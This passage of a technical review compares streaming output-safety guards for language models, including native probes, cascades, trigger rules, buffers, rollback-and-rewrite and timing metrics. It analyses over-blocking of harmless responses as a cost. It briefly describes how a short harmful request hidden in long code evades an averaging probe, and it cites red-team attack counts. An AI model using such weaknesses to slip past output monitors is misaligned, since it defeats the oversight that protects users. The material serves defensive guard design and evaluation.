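| YuFeng-XGuard-8B | None (separate) | 0.833 | 0.881 |

Memory helps much more on responses than on prompts. On Qwen3.5-9B, the GRU adds 6.5 points to the stateless score on responses but only 1.4 on prompts. Of the two kinds of memory, the moving averages score higher on Qwen3-8B's responses and the GRU scores higher on Qwen3.5-9B's.

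PGuard's three-point lead over Qwen3Guard-Stream on responses comes from one test set, S-Eval, where PGuard's GRU version has an F1 of 0.881 and Qwen3Guard-Stream has 0.633. On the other seven sets, the GRU version averages 0.857 and Qwen3Guard-Stream averages 0.858. YuFeng-XGuard, whose category list PGuard adapted, also does unusually well on S-Eval, so S-Eval may suit guards that use this list. On prompts, PGuard's developers ran Qwen3Guard only in strict mode, which lowers its scores on ToxicChat and OpenAI Moderation. So PGuard roughly equals Qwen3Guard-Stream in F1, and it does so without a second language model.

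The GRU version, however, over-blocks more than Qwen3Guard-Stream. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless requests that look harmful, it flagged 7.2% of acceptable responses, while Qwen3Guard-Stream flagged 0.1%. On responses from two collections of supposedly benign traffic, the rates were 2.5% and 1.0%. A general chat product that blocked 2.5% of its harmless answers would annoy many users, so an operator would need to raise the thresholds and accept lower recall.

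A larger generator doesn't necessarily make a better guard. The GRU version's F1 on text responses was 0.860 with the 9B generator, 0.863 with a 35B one and 0.857 with a 122B one.

### Overhead

PGuard's best-known overhead figure is a 0.82% to 2.26% loss of throughput (tokens generated per second) on Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Throughput fell by 0.8–1.2% with the stateless version, 1.4–1.7% with the GRU and 2.1–2.3% with the moving averages. These tests used eight simultaneous requests, prompts of 2,048 to 8,192 tokens and answers of 512 tokens. On smaller generators, the loss reached 2.9%.

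The loss is much larger than the number of operations alone would account for, because a GPU takes time to start each operation, however small, and a badly placed transfer of scores can leave it idle. Before optimisation, the version with moving averages reduced the 122B generator's throughput by about 4.6%. The developers merged many small operations, sent the scores out in the background and computed them only at intervals. The accuracy tests computed scores every ten tokens, though the memory still updates at every token. A team that attaches a classifier to its generator without these optimisations will probably lose more throughput.

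The GRU also needs much less memory than Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B. Its state takes less than two kilobytes per conversation on each GPU, compared with about 147 kilobytes per token, and its weights take about 0.03 GB instead of 8 GB.

### Anthropic's probe and its second stage

Anthropic and Google build their own generators, so they can read hidden states that their customers can't. The 2025 classifiers from Sharma and colleagues ran as models separate from the generator. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with a two-stage cascade that starts with a linear probe on the generator's hidden states.

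Their probe uses every layer of the generator. In their tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, probes that used fewer layers let more attacks through. When deployed, the probe replaces the 16-token smoothing from training with a moving average, which requires storing one number instead of the last 16. At equal refusal rates on ordinary chats, it nearly matched a classifier made from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, but it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

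The second stage combines the probe's raw value with that of the Haiku classifier:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is 1.10 − 1.35 = −0.25, or a probability of 44%. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. The probe's scores were less correlated with the Haiku classifier's scores than a second classifier's scores were.

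| Anthropic's system | Relative compute | Queries refused in production |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that sees prompt and response | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two separate classifiers | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last row uses about 40 times less compute than the single classifier, partly because of newer models and better software. The probe itself accounts for the drop from 27.8 to 3.5, which can be worked out from the paper's other figures. In the cascade of separate classifiers, the first stage used 77% of the compute, so removing it leaves 6.4. The second stage then handles about 5.5% of traffic instead of 10%, which reduces 6.4 to 3.5.

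The evidence that the final system is also harder to break is weak. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the rate for the cascade of separate classifiers, they would have found 1.7 on average, so finding only one could easily be luck. The low refusal rate applies to a narrow set of topics that few people ask about. A guard that covers insults, self-harm and fraud has many more chances to flag harmless text.

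### Google's probes and long prompts

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on a middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They tested the probes only on prompts, but they also showed how one way of combining token scores can fail on long text.

Some of the test prompts hid a short harmful request in a lot of computer code. Suppose 100 harmful tokens score 5 and the other 899,900 score −1. The average is −0.999, almost the same as for harmless code. Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the request, but then any one of the hundreds of thousands of tokens in harmless code can cause a false alarm.

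| How the probe combines token scores | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Highest value of a moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest weighted average over ten neighbouring tokens | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The third method learns how much weight to give each token in the window, and the researchers chose it for further tests. Training a different probe directly on long prompts gave similar accuracy but took 22 times as much compute.

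Their cascade uses two thresholds. The probe clears prompts that score below the lower threshold and flags those above the upper one, and a language model judges the rest. Sending 8% of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars were wide. At one setting, the cascade beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost. On short, ordinary prompts, the probe alone wrongly flagged 0.7% and Flash 0.3%. Kramár and colleagues say this work informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

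### What a second stage can correct

A cascade uses an average of c₁ + f × c₂ compute per response, where c₁ and c₂ are the compute used by the first and second stages and f is the share of traffic that the first stage passes on. A native guard makes c₁ very small, so the operator mainly has to choose f. If the second stage sees only flagged text, it can remove false alarms but can't catch harmful text that the first stage missed. If the first stage catches 90% of harmful responses and the second confirms 95% of those, the cascade catches 85.5%.

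PGuard's developers tested such a cascade with YuFeng-XGuard as the second stage. On jailbreak prompts and the generator's responses to them, F1 rose from 95.2 for PGuard alone to 96.7. Recall stayed at 95.2%, so all of the gain came from precision. The test may have been tiny, since the published percentages exactly fit 40 harmful prompts and 22 harmful responses. At that size, adding YuFeng-XGuard would only have removed two false alarms.

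On harmless traffic, PGuard flagged 0.215% of responses in the Alpaca collection of ordinary instructions. The second stage, YuFeng-XGuard, therefore ran on only about one response in 465. It cleared about three quarters of those, leaving 16 responses (0.056%) blocked.

PGuard's first stage probably flagged too few responses for a cascade. It sent about four harmless responses to the second stage for each response the cascade blocked, whereas Anthropic's probe sends on about 110 exchanges for each refusal. The two systems handle different traffic, but Anthropic also deliberately sets a low threshold, because a false alarm at the first stage only triggers one extra check. A lower threshold would probably have let PGuard catch some of the harmful responses it missed.

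### Access and retraining

A native guard needs access to the generator's hidden states while the generator runs. A company that hosts an open model can provide this access, although the integration takes work, and PGuard currently supports SGLang but not vLLM. A company that uses Anthropic's or Google's models through an API that returns only text can't install a native guard, so it has to rely on the provider's guard and policy or run a separate guard.

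Each new generator also needs its own guard. A probe's weights apply to particular numbers in one model's hidden state, and those numbers mean something else in another model. PGuard's developers must choose the layers again, retrain the classifier and recalibrate the thresholds even for a new generator from the same family. Retraining can be quick. Li and colleagues trained Kelp on 9,000 samples in about an hour. They also found that a Qwen3-8B guard could be trained almost as well on Qwen3-14B's responses as on Qwen3-8B's own, though Llama's responses worked less well. Testing probably takes more work than retraining, since a company that changes its generator every few months must recheck the guard's errors each time, in every language and category it cares about. A separate guard's weights stay the same when the generator changes, so there is less to recheck.

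How much computation a native guard saves also depends on the sizes of the generator and the separate guard it would replace. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B uses about 10 billion parameters for each token, so a separate 0.8B guard like the one from Lenin and colleagues would add roughly 8% to the computation, compared with PGuard's 1–2% loss of throughput. For an operator who runs several generators, or who expects to replace the current one soon, one small separate guard for all of them could be worth the extra computation. A separate 8B guard beside an 8B generator would roughly double the computation, which makes the case for a native guard much stronger.

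## From token scores to an intervention

Separate and native guards both output a series of scores, which the operator's software must turn into an action. The operator chooses a schedule for calling the guard and a trigger rule that specifies when the scores justify acting. The operator also decides how much text to hold back and what the product does when the rule fires.

### Trigger rules

The simplest rule acts as soon as one token's score passes a threshold. It is fast, but every token adds another chance of a false alarm. Suppose a guard wrongly flags 0.1% of the tokens in safe responses, and the errors are independent. The probability of interrupting a safe response of 500 tokens is then 1 − 0.999^500, or 39%. At 2,000 tokens, it is 86%. To interrupt only 1% of safe 500-token responses, the guard could wrongly flag no more than about one token in 50,000.

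In its tests of Qwen3Guard-Stream, the Qwen team counted a response as flagged only after two flagged tokens in a row. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls this debouncing, an engineering term for ignoring the brief flicker of a switch. If the guard wrongly flags each safe token with probability 0.001 and its errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly flags both tokens of a given pair is one in a million. A 500-token response has 499 pairs of adjacent tokens, so the chance of a false alarm somewhere in the response drops from 39% to about 0.05%. The rule delays a correct detection by only one token.

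Anthropic's probe uses a moving average of its scores instead. The table compares four rules on the 400-token burglary answer with a threshold of 0.5. The scores are invented, and every score not mentioned is 0. The moving average gives each new score 10% of the weight.

| Rule | One stray score of 0.95 at token 30 | Steady 0.95 from token 60 | Alternating 0.95 and 0.30 from token 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
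| Any token above the threshold | False alarm | Fires at token 60 | Fires at token 60 |
| Two tokens in a row above it | Ignored | Fires at token 61 | Never fires |
| Moving average above it | Ignored | Fires at token 67 | Fires at token 74 |
| Average of all tokens so far above it | Ignored | Fires at token 125 | Fires at token 294 |

The two-token rule is nearly as fast as the simplest one, but it misses harm when the scores fluctuate. The moving average detects harm in those cases but adds a seven-token delay when the scores are steady. A plain average over the whole response detects harm far too late, for the same reason it failed on long prompts in Google's tests.

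Qwen's rule also assigns the whole response the harm category of the second flagged token. If that category decides whether the user sees a helpline or a copyright notice, one token is a weak basis for choosing it. An operator that holds back some text before showing it to the user could instead use the most common category among the next few tokens.

### Errors that cluster

In practice, a guard's errors on neighbouring tokens are correlated, because those tokens have almost the same context. A guard that mistakes a fight scene in a novel for a threat at one word will probably do so at the next. The training labels of Qwen3Guard-Stream probably strengthen this correlation, because every token after the boundary has the same label as the boundary token.

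Suppose the guard still wrongly flags 0.1% of safe tokens, but after each wrong flag there is an 80% chance that the next token is wrongly flagged too. The false flags then come in runs that average five tokens, and about 10% of safe 500-token responses contain at least one run. The two-token rule removes only the one-token runs, which are a fifth of the total, so the product still interrupts about 8% of safe responses.

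In this example, the rule lowers the false alarm rate from 10% to 8%, compared with 39% to 0.05% when errors were independent. Requiring ten flagged tokens in a row would lower the rate to about 1.3% but delay the intervention by nine tokens. The 80% is an assumption, and the right figure will differ between guards and kinds of text. An operator can measure the false alarm rate directly by running the complete rule on safe responses from its own product and counting how many it interrupts.

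### When to call the guard

A token-level guard can score every token with little compute. A guard that generates its verdict as text takes tens of milliseconds or more per call, so operators usually call it less often. The average test response in *SentGuard* has 160 tokens in 16 chunks. Checking a response of that length would take 160 calls if the guard ran after every token, 16 if it ran after every chunk, and one if it ran only at the end. Checking only at the end is enough for keeping records, or for a product that doesn't stream.

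Fewer calls also mean fewer chances for a false alarm. If each verdict independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, 16 verdicts give a false alarm in 1.6% of safe responses.

Fixed-length chunks can split a sentence in a way that changes its meaning. If a cleaning guide says "never mix bleach and ammonia" and a chunk starts after "never", the chunk looks like advice to mix them. A guard that also receives the earlier text can avoid this mistake. Ending chunks at punctuation also helps, because each chunk is then closer to a complete thought. However, the chunks then vary in length, and a long one delays the check.

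### Holding text back

A buffer keeps the latest tokens hidden until the guard has checked them. With a 40-token buffer and a generator that writes 50 tokens a second, the user waits 0.8 seconds for the first word. After that, text appears at the normal speed, 40 tokens behind the generator.

The buffer gives a slow rule time to fire. If the harm starts at token s, the rule fires at token f and the buffer holds b tokens, then the user sees f − b − (s − 1) harmful tokens, or none if that number is negative. In the burglary answer, the harm starts at token 60 and the two-token rule fires at token 61, so even a two-token buffer hides all the harm. The plain average fires at token 125, so with a 40-token buffer the user would still see 125 − 40 − 59 = 26 harmful tokens.

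A guard that fires quickly and reliably is therefore useful even in a product that holds text back before showing it, because the operator can use a smaller buffer, which shortens every user's wait.

### SentGuard and StreamSafe

SentGuard, built at Fudan University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, holds each chunk of output in a buffer until a guard has checked it. While the generator writes the second chunk, the guard judges the first, and the product shows it once the guard clears it. The guard then judges the first two chunks together while the generator writes the third. If the guard flags the text, the product can stop before showing the new chunk.

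The overlap hides nearly all of the guard's running time. At 50 tokens a second, the generator takes 200 milliseconds to write a ten-token chunk, and the guard takes only 36 to check it. The developers estimate a total delay of 36 milliseconds for the average response, compared with 576 if the generator paused for every check. They replayed recorded responses using an average time per call, so delays would be longer on a busy service with some slow calls.

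SentGuard ends a chunk at every comma, full stop, question mark or exclamation mark, so its "sentences" can be shorter than grammatical ones. It makes no exception for decimals, abbreviations or web addresses, and would split a dose of "2.5 grams" after "2." Computer code with little punctuation could produce long chunks, so an operator would probably want to set a maximum length.

The developers trained the guard on StreamSafe, a dataset of about 8,900 full conversations and 52,600 partial ones. The conversations come from Aegis 2.0 and from simulated harmful requests, each with a safe and an unsafe answer. An annotation marks the first sentence with evidence of harm in each unsafe answer. The developers kept the full answer and also made up to two partial answers that end before that sentence, labelled safe, and up to three that end soon after the harm appears, labelled unsafe. This method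 takes far less computation than Qwen's rollouts.

Training on partial conversations as well as full ones raised the share of unsafe WildGuardTest responses caught within two chunks from 61.3% to 88.7%.

The next table compares SentGuard with other guards, all called after each chunk. It shows the share of unsafe responses that each guard flagged within the first two chunks, and the share of safe responses that it flagged at any point. The public averages are calculated from the paper's results on BeaverTails, SafeRLHF, XSTest and WildGuardTest. SentGuard's false alarm rate on StreamSafe is calculated from its published average of 7.41% over all five datasets.

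| Guard | Caught within two chunks, public sets | False alarms, public sets | Caught within two chunks, StreamSafe | False alarms, StreamSafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentGuard (4B) | 90.7% | 8.1% | 89.8% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B | 77.8% | 8.5% | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 84.3% | 11.8% | 52.0% | 45.4% |
| WildGuard-7B | 84.7% | 16.6% | 61.5% | 45.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 (12B) | 65.0% | 7.7% | 30.8% | 27.1% |

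SentGuard leads by a wide margin on StreamSafe partly because its training data came from the same source. StreamSafe also includes the generator's written reasoning, which often discusses a harmful request before refusing it. Guards made for finished text wrongly flagged 27% to 45% of the safe responses in StreamSafe, so an operator shouldn't assume such a guard will work on partial reasoning.

On the public sets, much of SentGuard's lead comes from WildGuardTest. On the other three, SentGuard catches 91.4% within two chunks and WildGuard 89.1%, although WildGuard raises far more false alarms. The measure also counts chunks from the start of the response, so a guard gets full credit for flagging the harmless opening of an answer that turns harmful later.

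On complete responses, SentGuard is about as accurate as competing models. Its average F1 is 88.7, compared with 88.5 for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B. If the average excludes StreamSafe, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scores higher, with 86.8 to SentGuard's 86.2.

### What the product can do

Once the rule fires, the operator has several options, and a product can combine them.

| Action | What the user sees | What the operator needs |
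|---|---|---|
| Stop | An answer that breaks off | A way to cancel the generator |
| Replace | A refusal or a prepared text | Text still in the buffer, or an app that can erase what it has shown |
| Warn | The answer with a notice or helpline | A reliable harm category |
| Log | The answer, unchanged | Storage and a policy on private data |
| Escalate | A pause, or nothing unusual | A larger model or a reviewer |
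| Roll back and rewrite | A pause, then a different continuation | A buffer and control of the generator |

A short pause is long enough for a larger model to classify the output, as in the cascades described earlier, but too short for a person to review it, so human review usually has to happen after the conversation.

The right threshold depends on the action. A mistaken log entry does almost no harm, but stopping a safe answer deprives the user of it. An operator could therefore log at a low score, call a second model at a higher one, and stop the answer only at a score that safe text rarely reaches.

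Stopping early also saves computation. In SentGuard's tests, it saved an average of 64 to 451 tokens per response, depending on the test set. The saving matters only for a product that would otherwise complete many harmful answers.

### Rolling back and rewriting

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *CARE*, describe a way to rescue an answer instead of ending it. The method, from the Qwen team and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, works as follows:

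1. Hide the latest tokens in a buffer, usually 40, and check the whole response each time the generator has written another half buffer.
2. If the guard flags the response, delete the buffer and return the generator to its state before those tokens.
3. Ask the generator to criticise what it wrote, starting with "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", and put this text in the buffer.
4. Check again, and repeat up to a set number of times. Then let the generator continue from the new text.

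With a check every 20 tokens and a 40-token buffer, the guard checks every token twice before the user sees it. The self-criticism becomes part of the answer, so a user may read half a paragraph of normal text followed by a sudden apology, even though the paper calls the process invisible to the user.

Most of the reduction in harmful responses comes from the self-criticism. Hu and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on prompts from BeaverTails, with up to five attempts. Without any intervention, 12.3% of its responses were harmful. Deleting the flagged text and regenerating it lowered this only to 10.1%, presumably because the same model with the same input tends to make the same mistake. Adding the self-criticism lowered it to 4.5%.

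Hu and colleagues also show that it helps to intervene only on flagged text. They tested contrastive decoding, which makes the generator avoid tokens that a deliberately unsafe model is likely to produce. When they applied it at full strength to every token, 6.6% of responses were harmful and the answers almost never beat GPT-4o's in a quality comparison. When they applied it only after a rollback, 4.6% were harmful and the answers won 49.6% of comparisons.

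Enlarging the buffer reduced harmful responses more than adding attempts did. With a 20-token buffer, extra attempts stopped lowering the rate of harmful responses at about 4.5%. With a single attempt and a larger buffer, the rate fell to about 1% at an average wait of 120 tokens. A larger buffer lets the generator return to an earlier point, possibly before it started on a harmful answer. Quality fell gradually in both cases.

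The Qwen team later used Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B as the guard in CARE, with Qwen3-4B as the generator, a 40-token buffer and up to five retries. They tested the generator both with thinking, where it writes out its reasoning before the answer, and without it. Each cell gives the result for the generator alone, then with CARE.

| Measure | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses, judged by Qwen3-235B | 47.5% → 85.7% | 43.8% → 72.0% |
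| Safe responses, judged by WildGuard | 64.7% → 95.7% | 59.0% → 88.9% |
| Quality score | 50.0 → 66.4 | 58.1 → 67.8 |
| Average wait with CARE | 70.1 tokens | 101.0 tokens |

The improvement in safety is large according to both judges. At 50 tokens a second, the waits are 1.4 and 2.0 seconds. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* attributes all of the waiting to rollbacks, but Hu and colleagues' measure also includes the initial wait for the buffer to fill. If the Qwen team used the same measure, 40 tokens of each figure come from the initial wait, and the remaining 30 and 61 tokens correspond to about 0.75 and 1.5 rewrites per response. The safety test consists mostly of harmful prompts, so rewrites would be much rarer in ordinary use, and the typical wait would be close to 40 tokens.

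The higher quality scores need more caution. A score of exactly 50.0 for the unmodified generator suggests that the judge compared each answer with that generator's own answer. If the prompts were mostly harmful, as in the safety test, the judge may simply have preferred safe answers. In Hu and colleagues' own tests, the self-criticism lowered quality slightly, from 58.3 with a plain retry to 56.0.

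Retraining the generator can work better than correcting it during generation. As described earlier, the Qwen team retrained Qwen3-4B with safety and helpfulness rewards. Qwen3-235B rated 86.5% of the retrained model's responses safe when that model answered without thinking, and 83.4% when it used thinking. The first result matches CARE's, and the second is 11 points higher than CARE's. The retrained model also needs no buffer. CARE suits operators that can't retrain their generator or need to change their policy quickly.

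### What providers do

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes classifiers that have monitored streamed responses since the Claude 4 models and are always on. When they detect a violation, Anthropic stops the stream with the stop reason "refusal". This counts as a successful response, so a developer whose software checks only for errors won't notice it. An earlier version of the page said that Anthropic supplied no refusal message and developers had to write their own. The response now includes a policy category and a short explanation.

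The developer must also remove or rephrase the refused message, or clear the conversation, or the refusals will continue. Continuing to refuse is a sensible precaution against a user who types "go on", but it makes a false alarm more disruptive.

Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists categories such as cyber harm and biological harm, but no severity levels. A refusal can come before any output or partway through, and Anthropic tells developers to discard a partial answer. A developer can also have another Claude model take over after a refusal. Anthropic sets each model's safeguards according to its capability, so a less capable model may be allowed to answer a request that a stronger one declines.

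In a streamed response, the second model continues from the partial text, which stays on the screen. Without streaming, the API drops the partial text and the second model starts again. For retries that developers set up themselves, AWS documents both a fresh start and a continuation from the partial output. Continuing gives the user a smoother answer, but it keeps the words just before the stop, which may include the harmful content if the classifier fired late. CARE instead deletes the last 40 tokens before continuing.

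In Microsoft's asynchronous mode, described earlier, a user may see 1,000 characters before the stream stops, or roughly five seconds of text at 50 tokens a second. Microsoft also warns that its Customer Copyright Commitment, under which it defends customers against some copyright claims, may not cover text flagged afterwards as protected material. An operator that chooses this mode for speed may therefore face legal risk as well as the risk of showing harmful text.

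Both companies charge developers for interrupted answers. Microsoft charges for the prompt and the tokens generated before the filter acted, in either mode. Anthropic charges for the input and any output already streamed. A false alarm therefore costs the developer money, as well as leaving the user without an answer.

Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails offers a similar pair of modes. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit for adding checks to a company's own product, also processes a stream in chunks. Chunk size in both involves the same trade-off as CARE's buffer. Larger chunks give the filter more context, but users wait longer or, if the product shows each chunk before the check finishes, see more unchecked text.

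### A Controversial token in mid-response

A middle level gives the operator an extra decision to make during streaming. Suppose the answer about paracetamol is half written when Qwen3Guard-Stream labels two tokens in a row Controversial. The medical service, in loose mode, can ignore or record the label, while the children's tutor, in strict mode, can discard the buffer and show a prepared text that refers the child to an adult.

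A general assistant may need something in between. It could keep showing the text and add a helpline at the end, or instruct the generator to continue without figures. It could also stop showing new text while the generator finishes and Qwen3Guard-Gen classifies the complete answer, so that only users with borderline answers have to wait.

Qwen3Guard-Stream's training labels never return to Safe or change from Controversial to Unsafe. Waiting for the token labels to return to Safe is therefore less promising, and a Controversial label isn't a dependable early warning of Unsafe.

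Published systems offer little guidance on whether a Controversial token should trigger an intervention. Qwen's two-token rule counts both Controversial and Unsafe tokens, and the CARE paper doesn't specify whether a Controversial token caused a rollback. If Controversial tokens did cause rollbacks, some and possibly much of the 70 tokens of waiting came from rewriting answers that a permissive operator would have shown.

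*SentGuard* documents its choice more clearly. Its middle label, "uncertain", covers partial answers that show signs of risk but not enough evidence for an unsafe verdict. More text could settle an uncertain case, whereas two operators can read a complete answer labelled Controversial and still disagree. The developers suggest that the "uncertain" label could lead to further monitoring or early intervention. They also mention using the guard's risk level to choose whether to stop the generator, have it refuse, or limit it to general safety information.

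The developers' main streaming tests count "uncertain" as unsafe, so they don't show whether continuing to monitor would work better than stopping. The method for splitting answers labels the pieces only safe or unsafe, so it's also unclear how many uncertain examples the guard was trained on. A fairly simple test would be to replay the same responses, stopping at "uncertain" in one run and waiting one more chunk in the other, then compare the false alarms avoided by waiting with the extra harmful text shown.

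## Measuring how early a guard fires and how much delay it adds

Two guards with nearly the same F1 can expose users to different amounts of harmful text. On complete responses from the StreamSafe dataset, *SentGuard* reports an F1 of 95.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, used as a guard without extra training, and 95.4 for WildGuard-7B. When the models judged the responses chunk by chunk, GPT-5.5 flagged 31% of the unsafe ones within the first two chunks and WildGuard flagged 62%.

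F1 can't show this difference because it counts a late flag the same as an early one. In the burglary answer, a guard that fires at token 61 lets the user read two harmful tokens, and one that fires at token 400 lets the user read 341. If a timing measure ignores safe responses, a guard can do well on it by flagging almost everything. WildGuard wrongly flagged 45% of the safe StreamSafe responses at some point, compared with 7% for GPT-5.5.

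### Finding the first harmful sentence

To measure timing, researchers need to know where the harm begins. In the Qwen team's timing test, part of its Qwen3GuardTest data, annotators mark the first unsafe or controversial sentence instead of the exact token, on which they tend to disagree. In the example in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, a user asks about a method of self-harm and gets a four-sentence answer. The first sentence gives general background, and the annotators marked the second, which starts to describe methods. The last is ordinary home-safety advice.

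The team discarded responses on which the annotators disagreed, leaving 813 plain responses and 569 that include the generator's written reasoning. This makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many responses that turn harmful gradually, which are the hardest to time.

On the plain responses, Qwen3Guard-Stream's first flag fell inside the marked sentence about 86% of the time. On responses with reasoning, the guard detected the harm within 128 tokens in 66.8% of cases, and in the remaining third it fired later or not at all. The team calls this "near real-time", though 128 tokens is about 100 English words, or 2.6 seconds at 50 tokens a second. The delay matters less if the product hides the reasoning from the user, because a guard that fires 128 tokens late may still stop the generator before the visible answer begins.

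### On time, late and miss

Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on the 813 plain responses, applying Qwen's two-token rule to both guards. They counted a result as on time if the rule fired at or before the last token of the marked sentence, late if it fired after that, and a miss if it never fired.

Measuring from the start of the sentence would give different results. Suppose the generator answers the burglary question with "Most families keep a spare key outside. Check under the plant pots by the back door. Go when nobody can see you." If each word and full stop counts as one token, the answer has 25 tokens. The annotators mark the second sentence, tokens 9 to 18.

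| The rule fires at | Measured from the sentence's start | Measured from its end |
|---|---|---|
| Token 4 ("a") | On time | On time |
| Token 13 ("pots") | Late by 4 tokens | On time |
| Token 18 (the full stop) | Late by 9 tokens | On time |
| Token 21 ("nobody") | Late by 12 tokens | Late by 3 tokens |
| Never | Miss | Miss |

Kavumba and colleagues measure from the end because a harmful sentence usually opens with neutral words. Measuring from the start would wrongly penalise a guard that waits for "pots" before flagging the answer. But measuring from the end is lenient. A guard that fires at token 18 counts as on time even though, without a buffer, the user has read the whole instruction. A guard that fires at token 4, before the answer contains anything harmful, also counts as on time.

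### StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream

The table gives timing results for several versions of both guards. The last column shows how often each guard wrongly flagged acceptable responses in XSTest, a separate test set.

| Guard | On time | Late | Missed | False positives on XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard-8B | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% |
| StreamGuard-3B | 92.4% | 2.8% | 4.8% | 6.0% |
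| StreamGuard on Gemma 3, 0.3B | 91.3% | 4.0% | 4.8% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, strict mode | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% | 4.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, loose mode | 88.7% | 1.7% | 9.6% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream-4B, strict mode | 91.0% | 2.7% | 6.3% | 4.9% |

At 8B, StreamGuard's on-time rate is 2.7 percentage points higher than that of Qwen3Guard-Stream in strict mode, a difference of about 22 responses. The 4B version of Qwen3Guard-Stream does better than the 8B version, trailing StreamGuard-8B by 1.6 points, or 13 responses.

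StreamGuard misses fewer responses, but it is no quicker on those it flags. StreamGuard-8B flagged 95.1% of the responses and was on time for 97.4% of those. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in strict mode flagged 92.1% and was on time for 97.6% of those. When either guard flags harm, it nearly always does so by the end of the marked sentence.

The test may make this look easier than it is, because the marked sentence is the first one in 91% of the examples, so a guard rarely has to avoid firing during a long harmless opening. For Kelp, Li and colleagues used a language model to locate the first harmful word in the responses they studied, and only 1.25% of the responses had one among the first ten words. The two findings are compatible, since the harm in a first sentence may come after its tenth word. But Li and colleagues also found that most harm begins later, after a harmless stretch, and Qwen's test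 has few responses like that.

### A test with only unsafe responses

All 813 responses are unsafe, so a guard can't raise a false alarm on this test. Its precision is always 100%, and F1 depends only on recall R:

F1 = 2R / (1 + R)

Kavumba and colleagues report F1 scores of 97.5 for StreamGuard-8B and 95.9 for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B. These scores follow from the guards' recall, 95.1% and 92.1% respectively, so they add no information to the miss rates. A guard that flagged every response at its second token would have an F1 of 100 and be on time for all 813 responses.

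Timing results need a false positive rate beside them, because timing alone can favor a guard that raises more false alarms. StreamGuard on the 0.3B Gemma model, the smallest guard in the table, is on time more often than Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B. But it wrongly flags 11.6% of the acceptable XSTest responses, about two and a half times as many as the Qwen model does.

The two 8B guards, StreamGuard and Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B, have nearly equal false positive rates, at 4.5% and 4.6%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 368 acceptable responses, so each rate means about 17 mistakes. However, the 4.6% may be the loose-mode result. The table gives 4.6% for strict mode and 5.4% for loose mode, but strict mode flags everything that loose mode flags, so it can't have fewer false positives. The two XSTest results were most likely swapped. If so, Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B has a strict-mode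 rate of 5.4%, or about three more mistakes than StreamGuard.

False positive rates from different papers are hard to compare even when the test has the same name. *PGuard* reports a rate of 0.76% for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B in strict mode on XSTest responses. Its percentages are consistent with a total of about 2,100 responses, so its developers must have used a different collection.

It would be better to measure timing and false alarms on the same kind of text, as SentGuard's developers did in the chunk-by-chunk tests described earlier. The table shows their results for Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B on each test set.

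| Test set | Caught in first chunk | Caught within two | Caught within six | Safe responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 64.6% | 76.6% | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| SafeRLHF | 76.5% | 92.0% | 97.7% | 15.3% |
| XSTest | 74.4% | 89.7% | 94.9% | 3.8% |
| WildGuardTest | 33.8% | 52.8% | 67.3% | 4.0% |
| StreamSafe | 25.7% | 36.9% | 90.9% | 12.6% |

The guard appears to fire very early on SafeRLHF and late on WildGuardTest, but it also raises nearly four times as many false alarms on SafeRLHF. The chunk counts include any harmless opening, so catching 37% of the StreamSafe responses within two chunks is a poor result only if the harm has started by then. An ideal test would combine Qwen's sentence labels with safe responses from the same source.

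### Trading false alarms for earlier flags

StreamGuard's training target for a prefix is normally the average of a judge's verdicts on 16 sampled continuations. Kavumba and colleagues also trained versions that use the maximum, median or minimum. If the judge flags 12 of the 16, the target is 1 with the maximum or median and 0 with the minimum.

| Target | On time | Late | Missed | False positives on XSTest | Average F1 on six response sets |
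|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 95.1% | 1.2% | 3.8% | 6.8% | 79.0 |
| Average | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% | 4.5% | 81.9 |
| Median | 90.1% | 3.6% | 6.3% | 4.8% | 81.2 |
| Minimum | 82.5% | 9.0% | 8.6% | 4.1% | 80.9 |

The maximum makes the guard fire earlier and more often, which helps on a test where every response is unsafe. It also raises false positives by half and lowers F1 on the ordinary response sets by almost three points. The minimum avoids only one or two false alarms on XSTest, too few to justify firing on time for ten percentage points fewer responses than the average does.

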